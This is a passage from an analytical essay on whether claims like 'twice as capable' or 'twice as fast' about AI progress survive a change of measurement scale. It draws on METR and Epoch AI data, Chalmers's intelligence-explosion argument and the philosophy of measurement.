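Newer studies at larger scales have found both growing and constant factors. *Model Carving* (2026) reports that the advantage of its training method in one family of models rose from 1.33 at 140 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 1.71 at 1.3 billion. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) also found advantages that grew with scale, up to 1.55. By contrast, *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) found that a standard design needed 1.13 to 1.29 times the compute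 of a new one, with no trend over four scales.

Researchers can also get different ratios for the same methods. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) studied optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. The advantage of the best new ones over the usual choice shrank from a factor of 1.4 to 1.1 as models grew from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, got a steady factor of about 1.4 over a similar range by adjusting the training settings properly for each size. With the wrong settings, the advantage quickly vanished. They note that a 2% difference in loss can translate into a 40% difference in estimated compute, so small tuning mistakes can greatly change the estimate.

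Because of that sensitivity, a large compute ratio can also correspond to a small difference in results. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. On the same assumptions, ten times the compute removes only about 30% of the errors.

The compute ratio between two models also depends on the choice of reference recipe. Suppose the transformer's α is 1.2 times the LSTM's, and a transformer needs ten times as much compute to match model B as to match model A. An LSTM would then need 10^1.2, or about 16, times as much. Changing the reference recipe raises every ratio to a power, and conjoint measurement left the choice of that power open.

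The same choice arises when a paper exponentiates the Epoch Capabilities Index, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) does. On its scale, doubling the training compute makes a model about 90 times as capable. Dividing the index by 6.5 before exponentiating would have changed "90 times" to "twice" without changing the paper's conclusion about AI speeding up AI research.

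### What a better system is worth

We could also measure a system by the value of its results. Going back to the two systems that succeed on 90% and 95% of tasks, suppose each success earns $100 and each failure costs something to clean up:

| Cost of a failure | A's average value per task | B's average value per task | B as a multiple of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $90 | $95 | 1.06 |
| $400 | $50 | $75 | 1.5 |
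| $900 | $0 | $50 | Infinite |

Each multiple is a genuine ratio of dollar amounts, and a customer deciding what to pay for B needs one of them. But the success rates are the same in every row, so the multiple depends as much on the customer's business as on the systems.

Fogelson and colleagues show that buyers with different needs can even disagree about whether one system is catching up with another. They ask whether developers with small, fixed budgets will catch up with companies that spend more every year. To see how the answer can go both ways, suppose a small developer's error rate halves each year and a large developer's falls to a quarter:

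| Year | Small developer's errors | Large developer's errors | Gap in success rates | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 2 |
| 2 | 5% | 1.25% | 3.75 points | 4 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 0.08% | 1.2 points | 16 |

Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be right. Because success can't exceed 100%, this engineer eventually has little reason to pay for the larger developer's system. The other wants the agent to work for as long as possible before the risk of failure becomes too high. If the error rates in the table are per step and one bad step ruins the job, the larger developer's system can handle jobs about 16 times as long by year 4. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier example, where halving the rate of fatal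 errors doubled the time horizon.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, provided that more compute never makes the score worse. On measures without a limit, the gap usually remains unless the measure grows extremely slowly. The same skill can often be measured both ways. In chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so extra strength no longer helps against people, but the Bradley–Terry strength of the best programs can keep rising. They conclude that choosing a measure means taking a view on which improvements matter.

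Revenue adds up what all the buyers are willing to pay. Fogelson and colleagues consider it especially important because it determines whether companies can afford to keep buying more compute. But it has obvious faults as a measure of capability. If a competitor gives away an equally good system, revenue collapses while capability stays the same. In a winner-takes-all market, a slightly better system can earn all the revenue.

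### Ratios of cost and ratios of capability

Measuring the cost or training time needed to reach a fixed score compares systems that perform equally well. Cunningham and colleagues mention that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. That ratio is large and real, but it compares the training times needed to reach the same capability.

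We could define capability as results per dollar, as equivalent compute or as money earned, and each definition would give it a proper zero and proper multiples. But the definitions give different ratios for the same pair of systems, and nothing in the systems' results makes any one of them the right measure of capability. These are therefore ratios of the money or compute that a capability requires, or of the money it earns. A buyer can check the claim that B does A's work for a quarter of the price, but adding that B is four times as capable gives the buyer nothing more to check.

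## Which claims about the speed of AI progress survive a change of scale?

A claim about the speed of AI progress combines a capability number with dates. A year is twice as long as six months in any unit of time, so any problem with a change of scale comes from the capability number. Some claims depend much less on that number's scale than others.

| Claim | What the capability scale must carry | What would undo the claim |
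|---|---|---|
| This model is better than last year's | Order | Nothing that keeps the order |
| B reached A's level nine months later | Order | Nothing that keeps the order |
| Progress is accelerating | Also the relative size of differences | Stretching or squeezing part of the scale |
| Capability grows exponentially | Also a true zero | Adding a constant |

Suppose the best models of four successive years score 1, 2, 4 and 8. If we add 10 to each score, we get 11, 12, 14 and 18. The yearly gains still double, so progress is still accelerating, but capability no longer doubles every year. It grows by 9%, then 17%, then 29%. If we instead take base-2 logarithms of the original scores, we get 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the acceleration disappears as well. The models are in the same order on all three scales.

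Conjoint measurement leaves the power of the scale open, but exponential growth remains exponential when the power changes. Squaring yearly scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, gives 1, 4, 16 and 64, which shortens the doubling time from a year to six months. Someone who knows capability only up to a unit and a power can therefore say that it grows exponentially, but not how often it doubles.

### A straight line and an exponential curve

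Epoch AI's capability index rises in nearly a straight line, while METR's time horizon rises more and more steeply when plotted in plain hours. The two charts show nearly the same trend on different scales, so there is little point in asking which one shows how AI is really progressing.

If each doubling of the horizon corresponds to roughly five index points, the 31 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 should correspond to about 6.2 doublings, or a factor of 74. METR's newer set of tasks gives a factor of 59, which is close for such a rough conversion.

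The choice between hours and doublings affects which advances look large. Understanding AI lists approximate horizons for five models, from which we can calculate the size of each step:

| Model | Horizon | Minutes gained | Doublings gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| o1 | 40 minutes | 36 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 140 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 540 | 2.0 |

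The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 is by far the largest in minutes but the smallest in doublings. It took six months, whereas the step from GPT-4 to o1 took 21. Progress therefore sped up on both scales, becoming about twice as fast in doublings per month and about 50 times as fast in minutes per month.

The blog post *how to game the metr plot* argues that the exponential trend follows almost tautologically from METR's logistic formula. This is partly right, because the exponential shape comes from labelling the tasks in minutes. METR's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so solving a few more per cent of the tasks multiplies the horizon instead of adding a fixed number of minutes. The steady improvement, however, is a finding. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. If models had stopped solving more tasks in 2024,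 the chart would have gone flat.

The shape of the trend may not last, either. METR warns that reasonable ways of extending its tasks to months or years of work could give quite different trends. For example, most projects that take people months involve collaboration, whereas METR's longer tasks are self-contained.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI reports that the best index score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

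Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully with four measures: the index, METR's horizons, a combined mathematics score and a score based on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. It first took the logarithm of the horizons, because otherwise any exponential growth would count as acceleration. For the horizons, "acceleration" therefore means that doublings came faster. It then fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models' results and checked how well each predicted the results of later models.

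Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and the rest, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. WeirdML showed no acceleration. Several other curves also fitted well, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. Korenblit also found a break in METR's data in early 2024, but thought a straight line fitted almost as well.

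Lewis suspects that the tests produced the bend. He estimates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, so the same improvement in a model raises its score on them more. They also concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models would be expected to improve most. Epoch AI's formula should correct for the difference in discrimination, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape, which is doubtful.

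METR's tasks may have a similar break between two kinds of task. About a quarter are single, short software actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs that need many actions in a row. As with the customer who needed ten successes in a row, a small gain on each action becomes a large gain on the whole job. METR's trend bends when models reach a total score of about 25%, which is where they finish the short tasks and start on the long ones. If Lewis is right, the index and the horizons share a distortion, so their agreement is weak evidence that progress sped up.

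WeirdML doesn't settle the matter. Lewis would expect no bend there, because it is a single test with low discrimination. But Epoch AI offers another explanation. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't concentrated on that setting in training. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real bend would be hard to detect.

Comparing companies is more informative. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in November 2026, that the 2024 bend came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models improved at their old pace until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. If a seam at a particular level of difficulty had caused the bend, Anthropic's line should have bent when its models reached that level. They were near the top of the index in 2024, so they presumably reached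 it at about the same time as OpenAI's. This is evidence against a fixed seam, though the data for a single company are sparse. It is weaker evidence against Lewis's other suggestion, that the new tests favour the skills of reasoning models, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

A sharp bend in a capability index survives any smooth change of scale. If the index suddenly goes from 8 points a year to 15, the change of scale multiplies both slopes at that moment by the same factor, so the second is still 1.9 times the first. Over longer periods, the ratio depends on the scale. The index gains 16 points in the two years before the bend and 30 in the two years after, which is 1.9 times as much. But if every five points double the time horizon, a horizon that starts at one minute grows by about 8 minutes in the first two years and about 580 in the next two, which is 71 times as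 much.

Smooth rescaling therefore can't explain a sudden change. A scale with a sharp corner in the same place can, and Lewis proposes that this is what happened. Researchers could test this by giving models from before and after 2024 a single set of tasks whose discrimination is the same at every level of difficulty.

### Half the time or twice the slope?

"AI makes research twice as fast" can mean two things. It can mean that a company reaches the same milestones in half the time. Suppose it would reach three milestones after 12, 24 and 36 months without AI assistance, and reaches them after 6, 12 and 18 months with it. We can give the milestones any capability numbers we like, as long as better systems get higher numbers, and the factor will still be two. In symbols:

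*c*_with(*t*) = *c*_without(2*t*)

Here *c* is the capability reached after time *t*. The factor of 2 stays the same if we apply the same order-preserving change to both sides. It is the same kind of multiple as the cost ratio between two systems, but it compares months instead of dollars. However, nobody can observe what the company would have done without AI.

The other meaning is that the company's score on some index now rises twice as fast as before. We can observe both rates, but they cover different parts of the scale. If last year's models went from 130 to 145 and this year's went from 145 to 175, progress doubled only if a point represents the same improvement in both ranges.

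Some claims about speed seem to need only the order of scores but also depend on the scale. A discussion on Todd's blog puts an Anthropic model called Mythos at "about 6 months of progress" on the company's version of the index. If earlier models had taken six months to move between the same two scores, the claim would need only order. But if no earlier model had reached Mythos's score, the six months come from extending a trend line, and how far the line has to be extended depends on the scale.

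The same applies to forecasts. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which many years of progress "at the current rate" happen within months. A forecaster can keep such a prediction from depending on the scale by describing the systems those years would have produced, such as those we would otherwise have had in 2032.

### What METR meant by twice as fast

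METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The published benchmark evidence uses the second meaning. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR compared slopes on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR expressed this as roughly two years of past progress in one year, a figure it derived from the slopes.

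That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. The estimated speedup ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Scales that describe much the same results can therefore give very different estimates of how much progress has sped up.

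Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have been more capable than their test results showed, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the data quite well. A jump weakens the argument about sharp bends, because the slopes before and after it are at different levels and a smooth change of scale can therefore alter their ratio.

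METR based its overall judgement not just on the index but also on interviews with about fifteen people at Anthropic and estimates of algorithmic progress, which may have compared the effort or time needed to reach the same result. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether any of it supports the claim in its stronger sense.

News reports blurred the two meanings. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". Most people would take this to mean that a comparable advance now takes half as long. A comparison of index slopes doesn't establish that, though it may be true.

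The assessment also contains a figure of the first kind. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This is a ratio of times for the same work, so it doesn't depend on any capability scale. But METR treated the figure as very loose evidence, and even an accurate one wouldn't measure how fast the whole company moves. If AI speeds up half of a project 12-fold and the other half consists of waiting for training runs, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic similarly reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

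The distinction could matter for safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. A company that sets a threshold as a multiple of its past rate of progress needs to say how it will measure that rate. If the threshold were two, the range from 1.1 to 2.9 would let the company argue either that it had crossed the threshold or that it had not.

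### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's findings as a sign that recursive self-improvement may be close, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. I. J. Good, the statistician who derived the Bradley–Terry formula from the rule that odds multiply, described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

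The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more exact form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Suppose people build an AI system that exceeds their own intelligence by an amount δ. Because it is more intelligent, it is also better at designing AI, so it builds a successor that exceeds it by at least δ. This continues until some system is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers says the argument relies on a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

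The requirement that each step be at least δ and the comparison with the mouse both need an interval scale. The proportionality thesis needs more than that, because it compares percentage gains in intelligence with percentage gains in design ability. Suppose that doubling intelligence doubles design ability. If we square every intelligence score, doubling design ability then takes four times the score, so the thesis would be true on the original scale and false on the new one.

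Chalmers considers how the argument for an intelligence explosion might fail. Perhaps a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total increase would never exceed about 21%, so there would be no explosion. But we could renumber the same machines so that each was 10% more intelligent than the last. There would be no diminishing returns on the new scale, although every machine could do the same things as before.

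If it were possible to build a machine 30% more intelligent than the first on the original scale, this series of machines would never reach that level, whatever numbers we used. The new scale would have no number for that level, since it already assigns numbers without limit to the levels below it.

This suggests a way to restate the premise without ratios. Let *f*(*x*) be the level of the best system that a system at level *x* can design. Suppose *f* is continuous (it has no sudden jumps) and *f*(*x*) is greater than *x* at every level from the first system up to some target. Then the series reaches the target after finitely many generations. If it didn't, the levels would keep rising towards some limit at or below the target, and *f*(*x*) would equal *x* at that limit, which contradicts the assumption. The argument still holds under any continuous, order-preserving change of scale.

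The argument therefore requires that self-improvement not get stuck below the target. This premise is weaker than proportionality, and it yields a weaker conclusion, because the series might take ten generations or ten million, and each might take a week or a decade. To conclude that there will be an explosion, one must also argue that the generations are few and quick. Those are claims about counts and times, so they don't need a scale of intelligence either.

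Chalmers partly anticipates the measurement problem. One version of his argument replaces intelligence with any capacity G for which increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G. Other abilities we care about need only correlate loosely with G. This version doesn't assume that intelligence is a single thing, but "proportionate" still requires a scale for G.

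Processing speed has a real scale. Suppose programs that design computers need two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. Because they then work twice as fast, the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Chalmers treats this "speed explosion" separately from an intelligence explosion. It could fail for many reasons, such as physical limits or experiments that can't be hurried, but the argument for it doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

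### Thorstad's reply

David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that Chalmers and others give too little support for the growth assumptions they rely on. He expects growth to slow because good ideas become harder to find, a process can go only as fast as its slowest part, and growth eventually reaches physical limits. He also argues that intelligence grows less than proportionally with hardware, citing research on tasks such as chess and weather prediction, where steady gains in performance required exponentially more computing power.

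The hardware argument depends on the choice of scale as much as Chalmers's thesis does. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 120 points to a chess program's Elo rating. Thorstad could say that performance rises by only a fixed amount each time. A defender of Chalmers could reply that, in the same games, each 120-point gain doubles the program's Bradley–Terry strength, so strength is proportional to computing power.

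His other objections are easier to restate. Economists have found that it takes about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s. Density and numbers of researchers both have true zeros. For AI, the objection would be that each generation needs so much more work than the last that designers take longer to finish it, even though they are better. A bottleneck or a physical limit could also create a level at which *f*(*x*) equals *x*. A defender of the explosion has to answer these objections, because no change of scale removes them.

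A simple growth model shows which parts of the dispute can survive a change of power. Suppose capability *A* grows according to this equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*

If *p* is 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is greater than 1, *A* becomes infinite at a definite date. Squaring the capability scale changes a *p* of 1.5 to 1.25 but leaves a *p* of 1 unchanged. Raising the scale to a positive power can therefore change the value of *p*, but not whether it is above or below 1, or the date when *A* becomes infinite.

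A prediction that capability will become infinite may not survive a change of scale. If we replace *A* with 1 − 1/*A*, the capability number never exceeds 1, even at the date when *A* becomes infinite. The prediction that AI will pass a particular level by a particular date is the same on both scales. Time horizons raise the same issue, since a horizon measured in human working time has to become infinite once AI can do tasks that no human can do. Todd notes in a blog post that this arguably reflects how we measure skill more than a true increase in it.

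## Is there anything in a capability ratio besides predicted task outcomes?

Anyone who complains that a number reflects how we measure skill more than skill itself is assuming that skill has a true amount. Philosophers have argued about that assumption for a century, mostly in relation to physics and psychology.

A ratio claim goes beyond observed outcomes because it also predicts the results of tasks that nobody has run yet.

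The harder case is one where two people agree on each system's chance of success at every possible task, under every reasonable setup, but one says B is twice as capable as A and the other says four times. Is there anything left for one of them to be wrong about?

### The argument from transformation

Suppose one person squares another's capability numbers and adjusts the rule that predicts task outcomes from them. "Twice as capable" becomes "four times as capable", but every prediction stays the same, so no task outcome could show that either scale is the right one. If there are no facts about capability besides task outcomes, the two people have nothing to disagree about, and "twice" is a convention.

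Some ratio claims still have content under this argument. "B has twice A's odds on every task" is true or false whichever numbers we use for ability, just as two short rods laid end to end still match a long one if we square the numbers we use for length. But if two people agree about the odds, the time horizons and everything else in the record, only something outside the record could make either of them wrong about the ratio of capabilities.

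Even in physics, where the units are good, a ratio can depend on how we define the quantity being compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts an example from the physicist Percy Bridgman. We could calculate a car's speed from the milestones it passes, timing it with either synchronized clocks along the road or the clock on its dashboard. Moving clocks run slow, so the two methods disagree at very high speeds. By the roadside clocks, a car at 80% of the speed of light is 1.33 times as fast as one at 60%. By the dashboard clocks, it is 1.78 times as fast, and light is infinitely fast. Distance and time both have true zeros, and both methods describe the same journeys correctly, but we can't say how many times as fast one car is as the other until we choose a definition of speed.

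### Defining capability by the test

Bridgman studied materials at pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had produced before. The existing gauges failed, so he had to devise new ones, and he began to wonder what a quantity is when nobody has a way to measure it. In 1927 he proposed that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations we use to measure it, a view now known as operationalism. On this view, a ruler and a light signal measure two different kinds of length. Bridgman let scientists use one name for both, purely as a practical convenience, if the results agreed wherever they could use both methods.

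An operationalist can easily make sense of ratio claims about AI. METR's procedure yields a number of minutes, so "B's time horizon is twice A's" is either right or wrong. When METR changed its tasks, the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's rose from 16 to 59. An operationalist could accept both figures, because the new tasks define a new quantity. Perrier comes close to this view when he writes that what AI is depends on how we choose to measure it, although he also wants the numbers to mirror relations among systems.

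Bridgman also warned that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff", so we can extrapolate to quantities we can't measure. For example, nobody can time a person on a task that takes 800,000 years, so by his standard a horizon of 444 billion minutes doesn't yet mean anything.

But operationalism implies that no test can be bad at measuring what it measures. If a coding benchmark's answer key contains errors, we want to say that the benchmark mismeasures coding ability. A strict operationalist would have to say that it perfectly measures whatever it measures. Bertrand Russell made a related objection in 1928. As *Operationism again* explains, if two methods of measurement always give two concepts, then so do two rulers, or even the same ruler used at two different times. The philosopher Carl Hempel later complained that scientists would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature,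 when they want a few concepts connected by laws.

The problem is especially serious for capability indices. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden consider a three-question test in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. For an operationalist, the first two questions measure one thing and the last two measure another, so an operationalist cannot even suggest that all three measure the same ability. Epoch AI compares models tested on different benchmarks, which makes sense only if different benchmarks can measure the same thing.

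Operationalism also gives no reason to prefer either of the two people's scales. After the same test, we can report B's strength or its square. Under operationalism, these are two procedures and therefore two quantities, each with its own ratio. Bridgman later conceded that equating meaning with operations went too far.

### Ability as a cause of success

Borsboom and colleagues defend realism, the view that a latent ability exists independently of measurement and causes the pattern of successes and failures. They point out that psychologists already reason this way. Suppose we test John and Jane and estimate that John is more intelligent. We can then calculate the chance that Jane is really the more intelligent one. If "more intelligent" only meant "has the higher score", our estimate could not be wrong in this way.

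They also contrast two kinds of measurement. Being dominant makes people more likely to agree with "I would make a good military leader". Socioeconomic status, however, is a summary of income, education and neighbourhood. A raise improves someone's status, but the higher status didn't cause the raise. Epoch AI's formula treats capability like dominance, as something that determines the scores. If capability is more like status, its ratios depend on how we weight the skills it summarises.

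In *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, Peterson describes the philosopher Hood's challenge to this argument. According to Hood, researchers can use a model in which ability determines the scores without committing themselves to the ability's existence.

Such models fit data easily, which gives Hood's position some support. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration in which coin tosses, scored as right and wrong answers, fitted the Rasch model perfectly, although nobody has an ability to toss heads. They also note that the averages and correlations behind the five-factor theory of personality would fit a theory with six types of people equally well. If we can't tell from such data whether people differ in degree or in kind, we can't use the data to say that one person has twice as much of a trait as another.

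Suppose the realists are right that some quantity inside B makes it succeed more often than A. The squared scale still predicts every outcome. A realist can consistently say that only one scale represents the quantity correctly, because the quantity may have causes or effects besides task outcomes. Similarly, we couldn't tell from the javelin throwers' win rates whether one threw twice as far as the other or 15% farther, but we could have found out with a tape measure. Realism therefore allows a ratio of capabilities to be a fact beyond task outcomes, but to find the ratio we still need another way to measure the quantity.

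Borsboom and colleagues themselves limit the sense in which an ability can be a cause. A standard intelligence model explains why Einstein scores higher than John, but it doesn't establish that intelligence produced Einstein's answers, because it contains no information about how changing Einstein would change his score. We do have that information for height, since giving Einstein platform shoes would let him reach the same library shelves as a taller person. Weinberger has objected that a latent variable must act within individuals if it is a cause at all. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) credits this argument with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind such models are.

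AI developers can train a model further, give it more time to think or disable parts of it, and then test it again. If ability is a single quantity, like height, training model A until it reaches model B's overall level should make it match B on every kind of task. One reason to doubt this is Hardy and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning goes with a higher score on one factor and a lower score on another. Even a perfect match would only support the idea that there is one ability. It wouldn't show how many times as much of it B had as A before the training.

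### What a system would do if it tried

Another way to go beyond test results is to include what a system could have done. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model can do something if there is some setup in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". By "trying" they mean only that the model's output is best explained as directed at that task.

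Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34, and it answers 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24 and stay the same when we write "plus" instead of "+". A model instructed to print 57 whatever the question will give the right answer but fail this test.

Leaving out the cases where a model doesn't try can reverse a ratio. Suppose model A refuses 80 of 100 chemistry questions and correctly answers 18 of the other 20, while model B attempts all 100 and correctly answers 45. B is 2.5 times as good if we count total successes, but A is twice as good if we count only the questions each model attempted (90% against 45%). Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on a narrow range of attempts, and A may have attempted only the easy questions. To check, we would need to find a setup in which A attempts the rest.

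They also recommend giving each model the prompts that suit it best, because identical conditions may limit one model more than another. On their account, a model can still have a general capability when a perfect content filter always hides it from users. The product with the filter doesn't have that capability, so the capability ratio between two products can differ from the ratio between their underlying models.

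This account also raises the question of what counts as zero capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a machine that picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is 1 in 10^50. A model with an even chance of producing that answer has about 10^50 times the odds. But Harding and Sharadin would say that the random machine can't answer the question, since an occasional lucky success isn't an ability. On their account, "10^50 times as capable" compares a system that has a capability with one that doesn't.

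This approach, which philosophers call the dispositional account, improves on reading capability from test scores because it covers skills that a system has never shown and excludes successes that come from luck or memory. But the complete record already includes what a system would do under other setups, so knowing that doesn't help us choose between "twice" and "four times".

Harding and Sharadin allow for one possible exception. Two capabilities, such as genuine understanding of language and sensitivity only to which words occur together, might produce the same behaviour under all conditions. Researchers would then have to look inside the model to tell which one it has.

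### The same answers from a lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, a machine that could hold a typed conversation as well as an intelligent person just by looking up each reply in a table. Programmers would have written down a sensible reply for every possible stage of every conversation, which is a finite task if the length of a conversation is limited. Nobody could build the machine, because the table would need more entries than there are particles in the universe. Block's point was that it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, even though it conversed so well.

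A table that reproduced B's chances of success on every task would have the same ratio to A as B does on any scale based on outcomes. If Block is right, "B is twice as intelligent as A" could be true while "the table is twice as intelligent as A" is false. Claims about intelligence would then have content beyond task outcomes.

If capability means what a system can do, though, the table has every capability B has, and a customer who only wants correct answers has no reason to prefer either. Harding and Sharadin accept something similar about a person who has memorised every Ming vase. It seems fair to say that this person can detect forgeries, even though they do it entirely from memory.

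Block's argument also doesn't provide a multiple. At most, it gives us a reason to say that the table has no intelligence and B has some. To get a ratio between A and B, we would have to measure something inside them, and it isn't obvious what. Storage would be a poor choice, because the table has far more of it than B.

New questions usually reveal when a real system is relying on memorised answers. Harding and Sharadin report that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of cause-and-effect questions, so its score there was poor evidence of causal reasoning. Because new questions can separate memory from reasoning, the two differ in their possible outcomes. The difference would be purely internal only if a system had a table with an answer to every possible question.

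### Can we do without the word "capability"?

If capability adds nothing to the record, perhaps we should stop using the word. Hempel, in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, examines a general argument that scientists never need theoretical terms. Scientists introduce these terms to get from some observations to others. They don't need a term that fails to help them do this, and if a term does help, they could directly state the connection it makes between observations and drop the term.

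Some terms are easy to replace. Wood generally floats on water and iron generally sinks, but some kinds of wood sink and a hollow iron ball can float. A better rule is that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. This rule compares weight per volume, so we could always state it in terms of weight and volume instead. If "capability" just meant odds of success against some reference task, we could replace it in the same way.

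The philosopher Frank Ramsey found a method that also works for terms nobody can define. Here is what it does to the Rasch model:

*There are positive numbers, one for each system and one for each task, such that a system's odds on a task equal its number divided by the task's.*

This sentence makes all the Rasch model's predictions without mentioning ability. It also leaves open whether the systems' numbers are their abilities, the squares of their abilities or something else. Hempel objects that Ramsey's method avoids theoretical entities in name only, because the new sentence still asserts that something exists. That is a good objection when the sentence is about electrons, but here someone who isn't a realist can accept the sentence and take it to be about only numbers.

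Hempel's main reply is that the dilemma leaves out how scientists use theoretical terms in uncertain inferences. White phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin and catches fire at about 30 °C. If a substance has the first three properties, it is probably white phosphorus, so we should expect it to catch fire at that temperature too. We reach that prediction through a hypothesis about what the substance is, not through a strict logical rule linking the first three properties to the fourth.

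We use capability in much the same way. A model that does well on ten varied benchmarks is probably very capable, so we expect it to do well on an eleventh. Hempel's defence of theoretical terms therefore gives us a good reason to keep the concept of capability, but no reason to say that one model is "twice" as capable as another instead of "four times". If we squared every ability score, we could draw the same inferences, as long as we also converted our starting assumptions about how abilities are distributed.

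### Keeping only the measures

A deflationist says there are only success rates, odds, time horizons and prices, and no further quantity called capability that some of them measure better than others. On this view, we can choose whichever measure suits our purpose, but it makes no sense to ask which is the true one.

Gregory Lewis takes this view seriously but thinks it goes too far, because some definitions are plainly bad. We may not know exactly what a happy childhood is, but we know it isn't proportional to the dollar value of the birthday presents. How fast someone can play the notes is likewise a bad definition of musicianship. If these words had no meaning beyond the measures we choose, we couldn't criticise the choice.

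Lewis is right, and his examples also suggest which comparisons a word's ordinary meaning can settle. Speed is a bad measure of musicianship because it can get the order wrong, ranking a fast, wooden player above a great one. Lewis thinks we can sometimes compare gaps as well. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is clearly much larger than the first. But it would be strange to ask how many times as democratic one of these countries is as another.

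One can therefore be a deflationist about ratios without being one about capability. The ordinary meaning of "capable" rules out many measures, such as the number of words in a model's answers, but leaves several reasonable ones that give different multiples. Where possible, Lewis would replace the general question with specific ones. To judge whether AI is a serious threat to computer security, for example, he would look at incidents, insurance premiums and tests of hacking ability.

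### How temperature got its ratios

Temperature was once in a similar position. People could tell hot from cold and had instruments that gave numbers, but they had no good reason to trust multiples or even gaps. Hasok Chang tells the story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Makers marked a thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into equal degrees. Thermometers with different liquids then agreed at 0 and 100 but not in between:

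| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, we would already need to know the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. AI researchers face the same problem when they choose a link function, the curve that connects ability with success, because they would already need to know the systems' abilities in order to check it.

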